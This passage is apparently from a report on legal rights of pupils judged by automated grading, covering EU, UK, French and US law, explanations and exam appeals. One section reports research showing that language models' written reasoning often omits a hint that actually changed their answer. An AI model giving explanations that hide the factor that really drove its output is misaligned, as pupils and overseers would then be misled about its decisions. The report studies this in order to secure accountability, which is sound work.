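Three years later the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar defence from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. When she asked what information it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted the data, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

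The Court ruled against SCHUFA in case C-634/21 on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score for the probability that someone will repay is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability. It found the effect on the woman significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

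The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision. The bank would have to give the customer an explanation without knowing how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would not have to explain it to her. The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. That matters for children, who may not know that software has judged them.

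The ruling would have weakened another defence of the 2020 grades, that universities rather than exam boards decided who got a place, because a university that had offered a place on condition of an A was drawing strongly on the grade. But the UK had left the EU by the time of the ruling, so its courts may take it into account and do not have to follow it.

### A machine mark that a teacher confirms

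Suppose software proposes marks for 90 history essays and a teacher confirms them. A pupil with a wrong mark could argue that the teacher's approval was a token gesture, which would not count under the 2018 guidance. She could also cite SCHUFA to argue that the software's mark was itself the decision because the teacher drew strongly on it.

Automated essay marking differs from SCHUFA in two ways. A school's software supplier normally processes data on the school's instructions, so the school is responsible for both the mark and its approval, which largely removes the gap in legal protection that troubled the Court. The credit score was also a prediction, whereas a mark assesses an essay that the teacher can read. The Court's other concern still applies, since a merely formal human step at the end would defeat the purpose of Article 22 just as easily in a school.

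It is also unclear how to tell whether a teacher has drawn strongly on a mark. In SCHUFA, the evidence was that banks almost always followed a poor score. But if the history teacher confirms 88 marks out of 90, she may have been careless, or the 88 marks may have been right. How she worked is better evidence. If she approved all 90 in 15 minutes, she spent an average of ten seconds on each essay and cannot have read them.

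On the most defensible reading, Article 22 protects a pupil whose teacher did not read her essay, but not one whose teacher read it and agreed with the software. Pupils will seldom know whether their teacher read the essay.

### The AI Act's list

The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by classifying systems by their purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including four in education: deciding admission or assigning pupils to schools, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests.

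The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A company cannot make its essay-marking system low-risk by requiring a teacher to approve the marks. Human oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems, along with others such as accuracy and risk management. The Commission would also assess a product as a whole even if its maker had split it into modules, and it maintains that national control over education does not affect the classification.

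The draft distinguishes summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a pupil improve. Only software that contributes to summative assessment evaluates learning outcomes in the Act's sense. The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, an online guide to the same rules, show where it draws the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
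|---|---|
| Software that proposes grades for quizzes or exams that count towards a final result | A pronunciation tool whose feedback only the pupil uses |
| A learning assistant whose reports a teacher uses when deciding end-of-term grades | A learning companion that adapts text for a pupil with dyslexia and does not affect grades |
| A placement tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | A tool that suggests courses to a pupil who is choosing for herself |
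| Software that recommends placements for pupils with special educational needs | Analysis of national trends in the education that school leavers go on to |

The learning assistant gives feedback throughout the term, like the tools in the right-hand column, but it is high-risk only because a teacher also uses its reports for grades. Under the draft, the classification depends on the maker's stated purpose. A company that sells a tool only for practice may therefore be outside the high-risk rules, even if some teachers copy its scores into their markbooks.

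Under the Act, an organisation that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a "provider", meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A school that used a general chatbot to grade final essays could therefore have obligations designed for software companies, which few schools could meet.

The Act applies only to AI, which broadly means systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The Commission's example about websites that match voters with parties excludes tools that use only fixed rules or purely statistical matching. Ofqual's formula, the best-known automated judgment of children, looks closer to those tools than to an essay-marking engine, so it might not count as AI. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers automated processing of any kind.

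### Minor tasks and the limit on profiling

A system on the list can fall outside the high-risk category if its role is minor. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a finished human activity, detect patterns in earlier human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment. The maker itself assesses whether an exemption applies. The Commission reads all four narrowly, and an "improvement" may not change the outcome for the person concerned.

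The Commission's education examples include a program that sorts applications by year group, a checker that finds ambiguous wording in a teacher's exam, and a program that suggests questions a teacher might use to assess a pupil's readiness for a course. Another tool flags a teacher who has suddenly started marking one group of pupils lower than usual, and a person then investigates.

The Commission also exempts a calculator that averages a pupil's grades for the year. Even simple arithmetic like this can have significant consequences, as Boston's miscalculated grade averages show. An AI system that did this calculation for a school could be exempt from the high-risk rules and still cause a child to lose her place.

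A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. The Commission expects education systems to profile pupils often, because they use personal data to evaluate pupils' performance or predict their path. Marking software that scores a named pupil's essay will probably count as profiling, which leaves the exemptions mainly for clerical tools. The draft is not wholly consistent, because it treats a tool that evaluates recruiters while looking for odd hiring decisions as profiling but exempts one that looks for odd marking by teachers.

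Profiling removes the exemptions from a system whose purpose is already on the list of high-risk uses, but it does not make other systems high-risk. According to the draft, platforms that track pupils' engagement and progress and give teachers insights should not be high-risk. A dropout score that prompts a teacher to offer help would therefore probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, however much profiling it involves. The same score would be high-risk if the school used it to assign pupils to a vocational track.

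These guidelines are still a draft, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The compliance software company Secure Privacy reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but expects national regulators to follow them.

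### When the AI Act's rules begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, including those in education, and to August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

If a company puts a marking engine into service before the rules begin, the rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A pupil who started secondary school at 11 in September 2026 will be about 15 by then.

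An engine used by a private exam company has no final deadline. An older engine that copies human scores could stay in service for years without a significant change. Products built on large language models may lose this protection sooner because their makers keep replacing the underlying model, but it is uncertain which updates would count as a significant change in design.

Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU provision under which a pupil can object specifically to an automated grade.

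### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Instead of giving people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, the article would say that organisations may take such decisions, but only under the existing exceptions for contract, law and consent. The contract exception would also become easier to use, because it would no longer be ruled out just because a person could have taken the decision.

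AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from a general ban. That describes the wording fairly, although the exceptions would remain a closed list. The new wording could still matter, because courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read conditions on a permission more generously.

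National governments have been more cautious. An early compromise text dropped the change to Article 22, which the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus*. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026), restored the wording of a right but kept the easier test for contracts. Under this draft, an organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

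The contract change would make little difference to most pupils in state schools, because their grades do not depend on a contract. It would matter more to a 17-year-old who pays for a language test to get into university. At present, the testing company has to show that marking her speaking test by software alone is necessary for the contract, which is difficult if examiners could mark it. Under the proposal, the company could use software alone even when examiners were available, though she would keep her right to contest the result.

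None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, announced that governments had agreed their negotiating position. Talks cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

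### The UK's new rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

This wording would make Ofqual's defence harder to sustain. Teachers ranked the pupils, but they were not involved in the later step that turned the ranks into grades using data about groups of pupils. Ofqual could still argue that ranking and grading were one decision. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could settle such a dispute in advance.

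The reform removed the general prohibition, so an exam board no longer needs a contract, consent or specific legal authority before it lets software alone decide a grade, provided it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. The older restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as a pupil's health records.

The same safeguards now apply to every significant decision made by software alone. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A pupil in England is less able to stop an exam board from automating her grade than she was in 2020, but her right to challenge the grade no longer depends on the legal ground the board used. The second change matters more to a pupil who already has a wrong grade.

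However, none of the four safeguards applies if a teacher was meaningfully involved in the judgment, even if the teacher and the software made the same mistake.

### The United States

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22, and no general rule gives a pupil extra rights when software judges her. Adults can have more protection in some settings. For example, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the main reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. No equivalent federal rule covers a pupil who fails a machine-marked state test.

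Some narrower federal rules help. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents see a child's school records and ask for corrections, but not dispute the judgment behind a grade. Civil rights law prohibits discrimination by schools that receive federal money, however they reach their decisions. The closest thing to "solely" is in the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, under which a school may not use any single measure as the only criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or what programme she needs. That rule would stop a school from relying only on an automated score or only on a psychologist's test.

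States and their testing programmes decide everything else, including whether a family can ask for a rescore. This makes rights uneven, but it has one advantage over the European approach, which is that a Texas school can request a rescore without proving that no person was meaningfully involved in the first score.

### Four judgments under each set of rules

The table treats each case as arising today, or, under the AI Act, in December 2027 or later. No person has read the machine-marked essay.

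| Judgment | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act | UK rules | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade from a model like Ofqual's | Probably applies, except in the smallest classes, where the teacher's grade stands | High-risk only if the fixed formula counts as AI, which is doubtful | Safeguards probably apply, with the same exception | No general right |
| Machine-marked essay | Applies if the mark has serious consequences | High-risk if the mark counts towards a final result | Safeguards apply if the mark has serious consequences | No general right; states decide on rescoring |
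| Teacher marking with a chatbot | Does not apply if she reads and judges the work; arguable if she just adopts the chatbot's mark | High-risk if the school adopts it to propose grades that count | Depends on whether her involvement is meaningful | No general right |
| Score for risk of dropping out | Applies if adults draw strongly on it for a serious decision | High-risk if it determines placement; probably not if it only prompts support | Depends on its effect and on how far a person decides | No general right; special education law bars reliance on a single measure |

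## Explanation: what a child must be told to challenge a result

A right to contest a mark is of little use to a pupil who does not know what to dispute. An examiner can quickly check a complaint that the marker missed two quotations in her second paragraph, but has nothing to check if she writes only that she deserved more. Whether she can make the specific complaint depends on what the school or exam board has told her about the mark.

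### Four explanations of one essay

Suppose a ten-year-old reads a passage about bees in cities and writes 210 words arguing that her school should keep a hive. Software gives the essay 2 out of 7, with one of the four points for ideas and one of the three for English conventions. Her school could explain the mark in four ways.

| Kind of explanation | What the school tells her |
|---|---|
| How the system works in general | The program learned to mark from thousands of essays that people had scored, and it gives a new essay the score that similar essays received. |
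| Which inputs counted | The program used only the words you typed, and it received 64 of them. |
| What would have changed the result | With a second reason and an example, your essay would have scored 4. |
| Reasons tied to the marking criteria | You got one point for ideas because you gave one reason and no evidence from the passage, and one for conventions because many of your sentences have no full stop. |

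The general account is the same for every pupil who took the test, so it contains nothing about a child's own essay that she could dispute. It might support an objection to the whole system, for instance if the program had learned only from the essays of much older children.

The account of the inputs immediately shows that the program received only 64 of the 210 words she wrote. An appeal based on this fault is easy to win because nobody has to judge the quality of the writing. But if the program had received all 210 words, this kind of explanation would not help her.

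A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. For a pupil whose essay scored 2, it is good advice for the next essay, but it assumes that this one deserved its score. It helps an appeal mainly when it shows that something irrelevant affected the score. If the school had to tell her that the same argument stretched to 300 words would have scored 4, she could object that length is not one of the marking criteria.

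The criteria-based reasons are claims about her essay that anyone with a copy can check. If her second paragraph quotes the passage twice, the stated reason for her low mark on ideas is false, and she can point to the lines. To challenge a mark on existing work, she most needs these reasons and confirmation that the program received the whole essay.

A grade inferred from other pupils' results isn't based on marking criteria, so explaining the general method matters much more. In 2020, the formula and the school's data could be enough to show that the best physics pupil in a class could not get an A*.

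### What the GDPR promises

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require an organisation that takes solely automated decisions with serious effects to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which cannot create a right by itself. Lawyers argued for years over whether the articles entitled people to an explanation of their own result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that they did not, and that a general description of the system was enough. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps a person exercise her other rights. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article on the AI Act, still treated the existence of this right as contested. On Wachter and her colleagues' reading, the ten-year-old would get only the first explanation in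 the table.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, so the explanation did not fit the decision.

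The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. It reasoned that a person cannot give her side or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used. Sending her a complex formula or a list of every step in the calculation does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the complexity of the system is no excuse. For a profile like the woman's, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

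Ofqual published every term of its formula, but the formula alone would have failed this test. The physics pupil ranked fourth would have needed an explanation closer to this: "Your school placed you fourth out of 20. Its past results, adjusted for this year's GCSE grades, allowed three A*s, so you received an A. In third place you would have received an A*." She could then see that she had to challenge either her rank or the school's past results.

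The ruling is of limited use to pupils because it covers only solely automated decisions and, like SCHUFA, does not bind UK courts. The counterfactual the judges proposed also suits credit scoring better than essays. A borrower can see that one more year at the same address would have raised her score, but a pupil learns very little from being told that a better essay would have scored higher.

### Trade secrets and other pupils' data

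A company that sells marking software might refuse to explain a mark because the details are a trade secret. Austrian law supported such refusals by generally denying people access to information when disclosure would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

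The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal someone else's data, as a pupil's rank could in 2020. Under the ruling, a regulator or judge could look at the whole ranking and decide which parts of it the pupil may see.

The procedure is slow, however. An Austrian court first found in the woman's favour in October 2019, and the EU judges answered the remaining questions more than five years later. A pupil with an admissions deadline in three weeks needs an explanation that does not depend on the secret. Criteria-based reasons usually qualify, because they describe her essay and the published marking scheme without revealing the company's code.

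### Words a child can follow

Article 12 of the GDPR requires organisations to communicate in clear and plain language, "in particular for any information addressed specifically to a child". The judges applied the article's general standard to explanations of automated decisions, so an exam board that owes a 13-year-old an explanation should write one she can understand.

A board might instead address the letter to the pupil's parents, which is sensible for a seven-year-old. For a 16-year-old, it would conflict with the idea in the Convention on the Rights of the Child that young people gain more say as they mature. The easiest solution is to write for the pupil and copy in the parents, since adults can also read plain language. For example, "Your response demonstrates limited development of a controlling idea" could become "You say the hive is a good idea, but you give only one reason".

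The Council of Europe lists explanation, reply and correction among the remedies a child may be owed when AI in education infringes her rights. An explanation can therefore be the result of a child's complaint as well as something she needs before making it.

### Nowak: the exam script as personal data

Pupils can sometimes obtain the evidence itself. Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, had repeatedly failed an open-book exam and asked the accountancy institute for the personal data it held on him. It withheld his exam script, which it did not consider personal data. In December 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-434/16 that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the answers showed his knowledge and way of thinking and the comments were an opinion about his performance. His right of access did not extend to the exam questions.

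This right applies whether a person or a program marked the script. The ten-year-old can request her essay and the scores on each scale, and probably any comments the software generated, since these also assess her performance. With the essay and the marking criteria she can build her own case, even if nobody has given her reasons for the scores.

The right to correction is much weaker. The judges held that wrong answers are not inaccurate data, because the script is supposed to record what the candidate knew on the day. A candidate cannot use data protection law to improve her answers afterwards. But the data would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two scripts, lost some pages, or recorded comments that did not reflect what the examiner thought.

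If the program received only 64 of the ten-year-old's 210 words, the board's record of her essay is incomplete and she can demand a correction. If the program received the whole essay and misjudged it, it is unclear whether she can demand one. With a human marker, one can ask whether the recorded mark matches the marker's opinion. A program has no opinion separate from its mark, so either its mark can never be inaccurate in this sense or the mark's accuracy depends on the marking scheme. Cyndecka's argument about the International Baccalaureate relies on something like the second reading, and Nowak does not settle which reading is correct.

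Governments can also restrict access. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 exempts what candidates write in an exam from the right of access, so pupils there must rely on the exam boards' own arrangements to see a script. Marks and examiners' comments are not exempt, but a board that receives a request before results day can delay its answer until 40 days after the results or five months after the request, whichever is sooner.

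### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds an explicit right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, an affected person can ask for one when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system on the Act's list, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system, which would usually be the school or exam board rather than the software company, must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

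The article does not contain the word "solely", so a teacher's involvement does not remove the right. For example, a pupil of the teacher who confirmed 88 of the software's 90 marks for history essays could ask the school what role the software had played. An honest answer would show whether the teacher had read his essay, which decides whether Article 22 protects him. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an analysis by a Dutch research programme, likewise found the right most useful for partly automated decisions, which the GDPR mostly does not cover.

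Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A pupil graded by software alone would therefore request an explanation under the GDPR, while one whose teacher took part in the grading would request it under the AI Act. She may not know whether a teacher took part until she gets the answer, so it would be sensible to cite both laws in the request.

Other gaps could matter more. Nobody has to explain a system that falls outside the high-risk category, and AlgoSoc warns that companies may wrongly claim the exemptions for minor tasks. EU or national law can also make exceptions. The article sets no deadline for a reply, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), commissioned by Austria's social affairs ministry, notes the lack of detailed instructions on how to comply.

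The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should fill these gaps, because the AI Act uses the same idea of a meaningful explanation. BEUC wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the law, and reasons for any refusal within a short, fixed time. Its reading is persuasive on how useful an explanation must be but less secure on what it must contain, since the AI Act's "main elements of the decision" could mean less than the procedure and principles actually applied.

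### Whether Article 86 already applies

The rules on high-risk systems do not start for education until December 2027, but the text does not postpone Article 86. Article 113 of the AI Act sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the date for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and none of the exceptions mentions it.

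On a literal reading, then, pupils have had the right since 2 August 2026, the date given in *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial online edition of the Act. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns against assuming that every provision has been postponed and advises checking each one separately. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, takes the same view of obligations that the Omnibus does not specifically address.

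The opposite reading depends on the words "high-risk AI system". Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and it is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists these classification rules among the provisions delayed to December 2027, and *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed. If no system is yet high-risk in law, there is no decision that a pupil can ask to have explained under Article 86. A supporter of the literal reading could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which anyone can consult without Article 6.

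Article 111 is a larger obstacle, even if one accepts the literal date. Its exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole Act except the prohibited practices, so it appears to include Article 86. Schools and exam boards that use today's marking engines would then owe no explanation until the engine changes significantly or, for systems intended for public authorities, until August 2030. A court might reject this result, because Article 86 gives individuals a right and does not regulate software design.

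The most defensible view is that Article 86 formally took effect on 2 August 2026 but gives pupils very little they can enforce before December 2027. The same drafting has also made the duty to register high-risk systems unclear. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (2026) carries a report that the Omnibus left the article on registration unchanged, while the Commission's public register will not open until late 2027. For now, a pupil who wants an explanation should ask under the GDPR.

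### Parcoursup: secret deliberations and published criteria

France has already tested how much an education system can keep secret. Since 2018, most school leavers there have applied to higher education through Parcoursup, a national online platform. Each course ranks its applicants, and the platform uses these rankings to make offers. The government published the platform's code, but the courses' own ranking methods, which critics called "local algorithms", remained private. Many selection committees used a spreadsheet or similar tool to calculate a score from applicants' marks, then reviewed the resulting order.

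French law let a rejected applicant ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision, but denied other people access to the ranking methods to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. UNEF, a students' union, challenged this. In 2019, an administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered a university to disclose its method, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order a few months later.

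In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution, accepted that protecting the committees' independence could justify some secrecy. It also noted that an algorithm could not be the sole basis of a decision. But it found that keeping everything from the public after admissions had ended would go too far. It upheld the law on condition that every institution publish, after the procedure ended, the criteria it had used and the extent to which it had used algorithms.

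An invented example shows how much this gives a pupil. A course calculates a score out of 20 from final-year marks (60 per cent), the national French exam (30 per cent) and a letter of motivation (10 per cent). An applicant has marks of 13, 15 and 8, so her score should be 13.1, which is enough for a place because the last applicant admitted has 12.9. But somebody typed her French mark as 12, so her score is 12.2 and the course rejects her.

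If the university publishes only the three criteria, she learns that her French mark counted and has no reason to suspect an error. If it also publishes the weights and the cut-off, she can calculate that she should have been admitted. If it shows her the marks it entered, she sees the mistake without any arithmetic. None of this requires the committee to reveal what its members said about anyone.

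Publishing criteria serves a different purpose from explaining a result. It lets a union, a journalist or a parliament ask whether a course should consider, for example, the reputation of an applicant's school. A rejected applicant needs her own data and the reasons for her rejection, and under French law she has to ask for them. Parcoursup's course pages now show percentages for broad criteria before pupils apply, so the committees can evidently tolerate more openness than the original law required.

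### Whether a machine's reasons are its real reasons

A large language model can now write a fluent, criteria-based justification for any mark, as easily for a wrong one as for a right one. The justification may not describe how the program arrived at the mark.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on those before it. Reasons written after the score therefore cannot have influenced it. Reasons written before it can, but other features of the essay may still have determined the score.

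In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that an expert favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. These models are now old and the questions were not essays, so the percentages do not transfer to marking. But the study shows that a model's reasoning can read well and still omit the deciding factor.

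In *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (2024), Xuansheng Wu and colleagues had language models set out the criteria they used to score pupils' written science answers, then compared these with human markers' criteria. The two differed noticeably, and the models often took shortcuts instead of following the reasoning a human marker would expect. Giving the models good, detailed criteria narrowed the gap and made the scores more accurate.

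An exam board can run a similar check on a single essay. If the software's explanation is that the ten-year-old lost marks because she used no evidence from the passage, the board can add two quotations and have the software mark the essay again. If the score stays at 2, the lack of evidence was at best part of the reason. If it rises, the board should also try adding the same number of words without any evidence, in case the extra length raised the score. Each version needs several runs, because a language model can give the same essay different marks.

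Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon, whose company No More Marking sells assessments that use AI judges, defend the technology partly by comparing it with people. In *The black box of AI assessment* (2026), Christodoulou recalls considering whether human markers might be just as unaccountable as machines, and Wheadon doubts that anyone will fully understand how a model reaches its judgments. They rely on evidence that AI and human judges mostly agree. Agreement is evidence that the marks are reasonable, but it cannot show that the reasons given for a particular mark are true.

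Their comparison with human markers is fair, since an examiner may also think of her justification after deciding the mark. For a mark on an existing essay, a justification that the pupil can check is enough. She can compare the stated reason with her essay, and if the reason is false, she has a ground of appeal, however the software arrived at the score.

A justification is not enough when a child suspects discrimination. If an engine marks down a dialect, its stated reason may still be weak organisation, and the essay may really be a little disorganised. BEUC quotes the law scholar Margot Kaminski's point that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, while someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors counted. A pupil cannot discover those factors from one essay, so a regulator or researcher has to test the engine on many. A justification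 is also not enough for an inferred grade or a prediction, because there is no work to compare it with.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is stricter than this practical test because it requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied". If software alone decides a mark that counts, a school that passes on reasons the model generated after marking may be breaking the law even when the mark is right.

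There is much less evidence on whether pupils can use such reasons to challenge a mark. A 2025 meta-analysis by Rogers Kaliisa and colleagues, covering 41 studies and 4,813 students, found no statistically significant difference in performance between students who received feedback from AI and those who received it from people. That is encouraging for learning, but a pupil can improve by following sensible advice attached to a wrong mark. The advice may even make her less likely to question the mark, because it sounds as if somebody has read her work carefully. Requiring the software to quote the lines it relies on would help, because a ten-year-old can see whether a quoted sentence is hers even if she can't judge whether her ideas are "underdeveloped".

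### The objection that pupils will game the system

Exam boards have a serious reason to keep their marking methods secret. Software may score essays on features that often accompany good writing, such as length or rare words. Once pupils know these features, they can produce them without writing any better, and the marks lose their meaning. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with students to build a program whose nonsense essays earned high scores from commercial marking software.

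Christodoulou and Wheadon accept that an AI that rewarded long-windedness would eventually lead teachers to teach it. Christodoulou reports that she has tried to think like an attacker and found no systematic way to win undeserved marks from her company's AI judges. If she is right, disclosure would do little harm. But a company is not the best judge of its own product's weaknesses, and thousands of motivated teenagers will search harder than she has.

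An indirect sign of good writing can be a good measure as long as nobody aims at it. The usual reply, that an engine was never measuring writing properly if pupils can game it once they know how it works, therefore goes slightly too far. But secrecy protects such a sign poorly and unequally. A tutoring company with similar software can find the signs by trial and error and teach them to pupils whose parents pay, while everyone else goes on believing that the published criteria decide the mark.

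The risk also depends on what the board discloses. An engine's weights would help someone planning to cheat, and a pupil does not need them to appeal. Counterfactuals are riskier than they look, because a tutoring company could collect thousands from its clients and work out roughly what the engine rewards. Reasons based on criteria that every pupil already has reveal almost nothing new, and a pupil who adds evidence from the passage to meet those criteria improves the essay.

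## Appeals: who may bring one, on what grounds and at what cost

A pupil who can show that the stated reason for her mark is false still needs somebody with a duty to look at it again. An appeal is a formal request that a body reconsider a result on stated grounds. Its value to her depends on who may bring one, on what grounds, who pays, and whether the result can go down. Suppose one exam board lets any pupil appeal free of charge, with no risk to her grade, while another accepts appeals only from head teachers, charges £50 and may lower the mark. A girl two marks short of a university place would almost certainly appeal if her exam were with the first board. With the second, she would need her head teacher's agreement and someone to pay the fee, and she would have to risk a lower mark.

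England's arrangements for GCSEs and A levels resemble the second board's. They developed around human examiners, but would probably still apply if a board used software for part of the marking.

### The ordinary route in England

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), the exam boards' membership body, publishes common rules each year. Under its *Post-Results Services* (2026), a school may ask for a copy of a pupil's marked script after results are out, if the pupil agrees in writing. Pupils normally get to see their answers this way. Since 2022, according to Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025), boards have had to supply GCSE scripts before the deadline for challenging marks. Schools can therefore look for errors before they spend any money.

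The school can use the script and the published mark scheme to decide whether to go further. The table gives JCQ's time limits and the fees listed on the *Exams Administration* page of AQA, one of England's four main exam boards.

| Step | What the board does | Time limit | AQA's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical re-check | Looks for unmarked answers and for mistakes in adding or recording marks | 10 days | £9.70 |
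| Review of marking | Looks for marking errors and corrects any it finds | 20 days, or 15 for urgent A level cases | £44.85 for a GCSE paper, £51.95 for an A level paper |
| Preliminary appeal | Has an officer with no earlier involvement consider the case | 42 days | £133.20 |
| Appeal hearing | Puts the case to a panel of at least three people, one of them independent of the board | 70 days | £228.20 |

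A review of marking is narrower than a re-mark because the reviewer may correct only marking errors. JCQ's *A guide to the awarding organisations’ appeals processes* (2026) defines a marking error, in Ofqual's words, as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" for that work under the board's criteria and procedures. For example, if reasonable examiners could give an essay anything from 14 to 17 out of 25, a reviewer who would have given it 17 must leave a mark of 14 unchanged but must correct a mark of 11.

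The grounds of appeal are that an error remains after the review, or that the board did not apply its procedures consistently, properly or fairly. The school must say where the error is, preferably with references to the mark scheme. The panel members at a hearing are not subject experts and may not use their own academic judgment. The final step is Ofqual's Examination Procedures Review Service, which Ofqual's *Background information for appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2026) describes as a check on whether the board followed its procedures and used them properly and fairly.

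Boards published A level results on 13 August 2026. If a school had filed each request on the first possible day, and the board had used all the time it was allowed for an urgent review, a preliminary appeal and a hearing, the case would have ended on 18 December, long after university courses began. But reviews usually take much less time than the limits allow. Urgent A level reviews averaged 3.5 days in summer 2025.

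Taking one GCSE paper from review to hearing costs £406.25 at AQA if the pupil loses at every stage. Most boards charge similar fees. *Post Results Information*, St Michael's Catholic School's list for summer 2026, gives £45 to £68 for reviewing one GCSE paper. Boards waive the review fee when the overall grade changes, and refund an appeal fee when they uphold the appeal. A pupil who gains four marks but stays in the same grade still pays for the review, although the board has admitted a mistake.

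### How often results change

Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives the latest figures for reviews. In summer 2025, schools challenged about 302,000 of the 6.5 million grades (4.6 per cent), and exam boards changed about 73,000 (1.1 per cent of all grades). Roughly one challenge in four led to a grade change at both GCSE and A level. About one GCSE pupil in six had at least one grade challenged.

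Boards raised about 72,600 grades and lowered about 250. Marks fell much more often. About three in ten GCSE papers whose mark changed on review lost marks. Grades probably fell less often because schools pick pupils who are just below a grade boundary. Grade 3 is the most frequently challenged GCSE grade, because many colleges and employers want a 4. A pupil one mark short of a 4 can usually lose two or three marks and keep her 3. A pupil just above the lower boundary could lose her grade, and JCQ does not let her withdraw the request or recover the old mark after a review has gone against her.

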